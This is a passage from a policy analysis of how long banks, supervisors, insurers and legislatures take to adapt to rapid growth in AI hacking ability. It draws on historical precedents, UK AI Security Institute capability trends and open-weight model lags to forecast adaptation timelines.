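| Mythos Preview, April 2026: ECB's request to banks | 3 months | None | Over 3.8 months | Over 6.8 months |

(Rounding accounts for small differences in the totals.)

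Several of these totals depend on a debatable date. The response to September 2001 took 15.6 months counted from the attacks, but eight years counted from the Air France hijacking of 1994. In the pipeline row, the FBI recognised the threat and a different agency, the TSA, gave the order. The last row stops at the deadline for banks' plans, so its total will grow.

The five completed adjustments took between 15.6 months and five years, with a median of three to three and a half years. If the next adjustment were a random draw from the same kind of event, it would have a one-in-six chance of being faster than all five, a one-in-six chance of being slower than all five, and a two-in-three chance of falling within their range. That range is too wide to plan a repair programme around. Even these odds overstate the evidence, because two of the five cases concern the same threat.

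Accounting for what has already happened narrows the forecast range. In 2026 the first authorities accepted the change within one to three months, because a developer had announced it. In four of the five earlier cases, institutions took 13 to 20 months to go from accepting a change to having a working rule. The exception was passenger searches, which took longer because airlines found it cheaper to let hijackers fly to Cuba. Adding two months for recognition gives 15 to 22 months, so the response to Mythos Preview would be working between July 2027 and February 2028.

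### How fast hacking ability grows

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures a model's hacking ability by the length of task it can complete alone, based on how long a human expert would need. The tests cover narrow tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in an isolated system. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of task the best models complete 80% of the time was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since late 2024 had fallen to 4.7 months, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. The estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any one model is left out.

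Other measurements are close. Results from the research organisation METR imply a doubling every 4.2 months for software tasks in general. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research measured a doubling time for hacking tasks of 5.7 months since 2024 and 9.8 months since 2019.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded AISI's trend, and the institute could not tell whether they were an isolated leap or the start of faster progress. It has since found that the rate depends on how much computing a model may use. The 4.7-month figure came from tests that stopped each model after 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that with 50 million tokens, the trend for models from the past year is about 60% steeper. With the higher limit, the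 best models can also reliably finish tasks of up to roughly 14 hours, rather than 2.

AISI did not calculate a new doubling time from this. Dividing 4.7 by 1.6 gives 2.9 months, but the two numbers cover different periods, so 2.9 months is only a rough guide to how fast the trend might be for a well-funded attacker.

### Growth during the lag

If ability doubles every *d* months and an institution needs *L* months to adjust, then by the time it has finished, ability has grown by a factor of

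2^(*L*/*d*).

| Time to adjust | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4.7 months | Every 2.9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.8 months (Mythos Preview to the ECB's deadline) | 1.8 times | 2.7 times | 5 times |
| 15.6 months (September 2001 to the baggage deadline) | 3.9 times | 10 times | 42 times |
| 28 months (mortgage losses to the bank buffer) | 11 times | 62 times | 800 times |

If AI capability doubles every 4.7 months, it will grow about 9 to 26 times over the 15 to 22 months that the response to Mythos Preview is forecast to take. A bank that finishes its repairs on that schedule will have built defences against attackers much less capable than those it then faces.

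The larger numbers in the table are arithmetic, not predictions. The trend covers less than two years, and the longest task in AISI's narrow tests takes an expert 12 hours, so nobody has measured what a 62-fold increase would look like. Losses may also grow more slowly than task length. A tenfold increase from two hours gives a model that can do 20 hours of expert work, about what AISI's simulated attack on a small company network requires. The harm depends on how many criminals use such a model and what they attack. The increase in task length is therefore a better guide to how outdated an institution's estimate is than to how much the institution will lose.

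Because the lag is in the exponent, shortening it reduces growth more than proportionally. Halving the lag from 15.6 months cuts the growth in ability from 10 times to 3.2 times. A board can also use the formula to schedule reviews of its tolerances. Ability grows almost sixfold between annual reviews, 2.4 times between six-monthly reviews and 1.6 times between quarterly ones.

### Adaptation buffers

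An institution has to finish recalibrating before attackers can freely use a dangerous model, not before the first such model exists. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the interval between the two an *adaptation buffer*, a limited period in which defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do. She argues that training the best model gets more expensive every year, but matching any fixed level of ability gets cheaper. An ability that requires a world-class computing cluster often needs only a good laptop a couple of years later. A government that tried to keep that ability out of reach permanently would have to watch more and more people, with less and less success.

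The history of nuclear weapons, the usual precedent for stopping a dangerous technology from spreading, supports Toner's view. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that nuclear controls required a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and that they were enforceable partly because bombs need enriched uranium. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had also urged governments to reduce the harm from AI abilities that have already spread, since controlling who builds AI gets harder as developers multiply.

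AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* suggests how long the buffer is between hacking capabilities appearing in closed models and reaching open-weight ones, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on narrow tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier, and about as well in simulated intrusions as one from almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Attackers would also save money, since a long simulated intrusion cost roughly $85 with Anthropic's models and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model.

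If the buffer lasts four to seven months and adjustment takes 15 to 22, banks would spend 8 to 18 months exposed to freely available models as capable as Mythos Preview. Toner proposes lengthening the buffer by having developers delay the open release of new abilities and researchers forecast them earlier, so that banks can start adjusting before the first model arrives. To close the gap by forecasting alone, banks would have needed a warning between October 2024 and August 2025 that they believed and acted on.

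There was some warning. OpenAI first published its framework of danger thresholds in December 2023, and one of its models reached the highest rating for hacking within three years. The company now defines that level as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. But a bank can't tell from a threshold's description when a model will cross it, and it can't easily justify spending on a danger without knowing when it will arrive.

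The estimate of four to seven months could also be too short or too long. AISI measured it on open models that had caught up with the best systems of late 2025 and February 2026, before the jump to Mythos Preview, and cautioned that it could not predict whether open models would match that jump as quickly. The next major Chinese model, Kimi K3, still trailed the leading American ones, according to AISI. But criminals may not need to wait for an open model, since Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says that attackers also buy access to closed models from illegal resellers.

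The NCSC took around two months to report a rise in AI-assisted attacks, although its job is to watch for them. In late September, Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers were issuing patches at record rates but that attacks had not risen to match. On 3 November, officials still saw no corresponding rise in the use of the patched flaws. Only three weeks later, the agency announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). The rise began about five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, but it does not show that Mythos-level ability had spread, because the attackers were using cheaper models against familiar weaknesses.

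### No level to adjust to

In most of the earlier cases, the danger jumped once and then stayed roughly where it was. Hijackers' capabilities, for example, changed little while airports installed scanners. The ransomware threat changed more. About two years after criminals turned to larger victims, they began stealing data, which made backups much less useful.

AI has kept getting better at hacking. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the designers planted no way in, unlike in earlier tests. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra got in on all 12 attempts, one of which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete,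 had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer". AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, and the network had no active defenders, so the result overstates what a customer could do to a guarded company.

AISI ran those tests from 10 to 13 November, less than two weeks after the ECB's deadline for plans that banks had drafted with Mythos Preview in mind. According to the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". If a bank had to start again after each such change, it would always have several unfinished programmes.

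An institution that follows steady exponential growth with a constant lag never catches up. With a lag of 15.6 months and a doubling time of 4.7 months, its defences are always designed for an attacker one-tenth as capable as the present one. It can close the gap by designing for the capability it expects attackers to have when the work is finished, but this is expensive and depends on a trend that two models have already departed from. It is cheaper to prefer defences that lose little value as attackers improve. For example, a backup that is physically disconnected from the network remains useful against a very capable intruder. A single jump in attackers' capability, however, can make a 14-day limit for installing patches useless.

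### Adjustment without a disaster

Most of the cases in the table are well known because something went wrong. Historians write little about institutions that adjusted in time, so the sample probably exaggerates how long adjustment takes.

The year 2000 computer problem is the best-known exception. To save memory, programmers had stored years as two digits, so many programs would have read 2000 as 1900. Some specialists had warned about this since the 1970s, and a 1993 article by the consultant Peter de Jager brought it wide attention. The GAO put the problem on its list of high-risk federal issues in February 1997, and President Clinton created a council to oversee the repairs a year later. The US Commerce Department estimated that American government and business would spend about $100 billion. When the date changed, a system that processed American spy-satellite images failed and some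 monitoring equipment at Japanese nuclear plants malfunctioned, but essential services kept running.

Counting from the GAO's listing, the repairs took almost three years, close to the median for the cases that ended badly. The programme succeeded because it started early. Organisations knew the exact date of the danger, could test their systems by setting the clock forward, and faced no opponent who would look for what they had missed.

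People still argue over how much of the money spent on Year 2000 computer repairs was necessary. Italy and South Korea did much less and also had few failures. They may have benefited from repairs that software suppliers had made for everyone, or depended less on old programs, but the comparison suggests that some of the spending elsewhere was wasted. The case is good evidence that large institutions can adjust before a loss, but it doesn't help much in estimating what a sensible adjustment would have cost.

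The sample is also biased in the other direction, because the table lists only responses that institutions finished or formally began. Existing airliners, for example, still lack secondary cockpit barriers 25 years after the September 11 attacks. The median would be longer if the table included every abandoned or unfinished adjustment.

### Whether harm will arrive gradually

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor instead compare AI with electricity and the internet, whose effects spread over decades because people and organisations had to change how they worked. In their view, what a model can do in a laboratory matters less than how quickly others put it to use. If they are right, institutions have much more time than the growth formula implies. For example, if harm doubled every 20 months while ability doubled every 4.7,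 ability would grow tenfold over 15.6 months and harm only 1.7 times.

Recent evidence gives their view some support. The NCSC said in November that none of the weaknesses in the new AI-assisted attacks were novel and that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said the danger was the discovery of flaws that organisations had "tolerated for far too long" (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*).

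The argument from slow adoption is weaker for criminals, who can use a new tool at once. In hacking, the forces that slow the spread of AI may therefore hold back defenders more than attackers. Those forces would hold attackers back more where an attack also requires laboratories, equipment or an institution's cooperation.

Gradual harm gives institutions more time to adjust, but it also makes a change in threat harder to recognize, so they have less reason to use that time. An institution that suffers one serious attack a decade would need about 24 years to notice that the rate had doubled, and insurers took two to three years to accept that ransomware had changed.

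The ransomware cases are probably the best single precedent, because they involve the same attackers, many of the same targets and some of the same regulators. In those cases harm rose gradually, and a change in method caught well-prepared companies off guard. The aviation and banking cases are better guides to what happens after one undeniable event.

### Defenders with the same tools

AI could shorten the lag. Horne said technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had patched more than a thousand in a month.

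But only part of an adjustment is technical work. Suppose half of a 15.6-month programme is writing and testing software, and AI does this in a tenth of the time. The programme then takes 8.6 months, during which ability grows 3.6 times instead of 10. Even if AI did the technical work instantly, 7.8 months of board approvals, supplier contracts, staff training and public consultation would remain. Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, warned in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Each new patch also adds to the queue at organisations that were already falling behind, so faster discovery of flaws can lengthen a bank's lag while shortening its supplier's.

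### The pace of AI law

Law moves more slowly than supervision, and the European Union's AI Act is the clearest measured example. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its rules for high-risk systems were to apply mainly from August 2026, but lawmakers amended the act that year. Liu gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, between six and a half and seven and a half years after the proposal. The 16-month delay for uses such as hiring is slightly longer than the entire response to September 2001 in the table.

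Liu also offers a stricter test, under which a lag ends only when a response changes an enforceable duty, opens a formal review, activates funding or delivers material help. Several of the rapid responses to Mythos Preview fail this test because they were only warnings. The American export directive on Anthropic's models, issued 66 days after the announcement, clearly passes. The ECB's letter, sent after 91 days, arguably does too, because supervisors are reviewing the plans it demanded.

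Governments may legislate slowly on purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio and a large group of experts published in February, describes an "evidence dilemma". As Xavier (2026) summarises it in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, governments that act too early may entrench badly designed rules, while those that wait for better evidence may leave people exposed. Xavier suggests triggers that tighten controls automatically, with a review of the rules every three or six months. This would suit a regulator that can change its own requirements, but a legislature rarely revisits a law that often.

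### What to expect from each kind of institution

The time ranges below are based on the earlier cases and what happened in 2026. Each range starts at a public, well-documented jump in AI capability, except for insurers, whose range starts when attackers change their behaviour.

| Institution | Accepts the change | New limit works in practice | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Days to weeks | Weeks to months | They can rewrite their own limits |
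| Supervisors with existing powers, and the firms they oversee | 1 to 3 months | 15 to 22 months | Nobody has yet tested the 2026 repairs |
| Insurers | 1 to 3 years | 2 to 4 years | They may act earlier on test results than they did on claims |
| Legislatures | Months to years | 6 to 9 years, or about 15 months after a visible disaster | One shocking event can change the timetable |

Developers will probably adjust first because they run the tests, but the cases here provide little evidence on whether their limits will hold under competition. Legislatures have the widest range of response times. Congress created a new security agency 69 days after the attacks of September 2001 but took 17 years to order secondary cockpit barriers.

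The cases provide almost no basis for a forecast about organisations outside all these arrangements, such as small firms without insurance. Some sectors may also get too little attention. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 federal documents on AI and found that they covered finance and healthcare less than experts' ratings of those sectors' vulnerability would suggest. This may matter little for finance, because supervisors reused general rules that the count leaves out. Hospitals would be worse off if they have no comparable supervisor ready to demand repairs.

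It is easier to predict the order in which institutions will act than how many months they will take. The order depends on the evidence they receive. Supervisors can act before anyone has lost money if a test reveals the change, as they did in 2026. When losses are the only evidence, insurers are likely to act before most regulators, as they did with ransomware. If developers kept a jump to themselves, or their tests missed it, institutions would therefore have to wait for losses and would respond more slowly.

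The growth figures could also be wrong because progress slows. According to Xavier, the OECD's scenarios for AI through 2030 range from a plateau to acceleration, and its analysts think current evidence cannot rule out any of them. If AI capability stopped growing tomorrow, banks that took 22 months to adjust would still be exposed for more than a year, but they would eventually catch up.

Supervisors could check the forecast for banks by hiring testers in July 2027 to attack a sample of them with the best open-weight model then available. If most of the banks withstand the attacks, the forecast was too pessimistic, and if most still fail the same test in February 2028, it was too optimistic.
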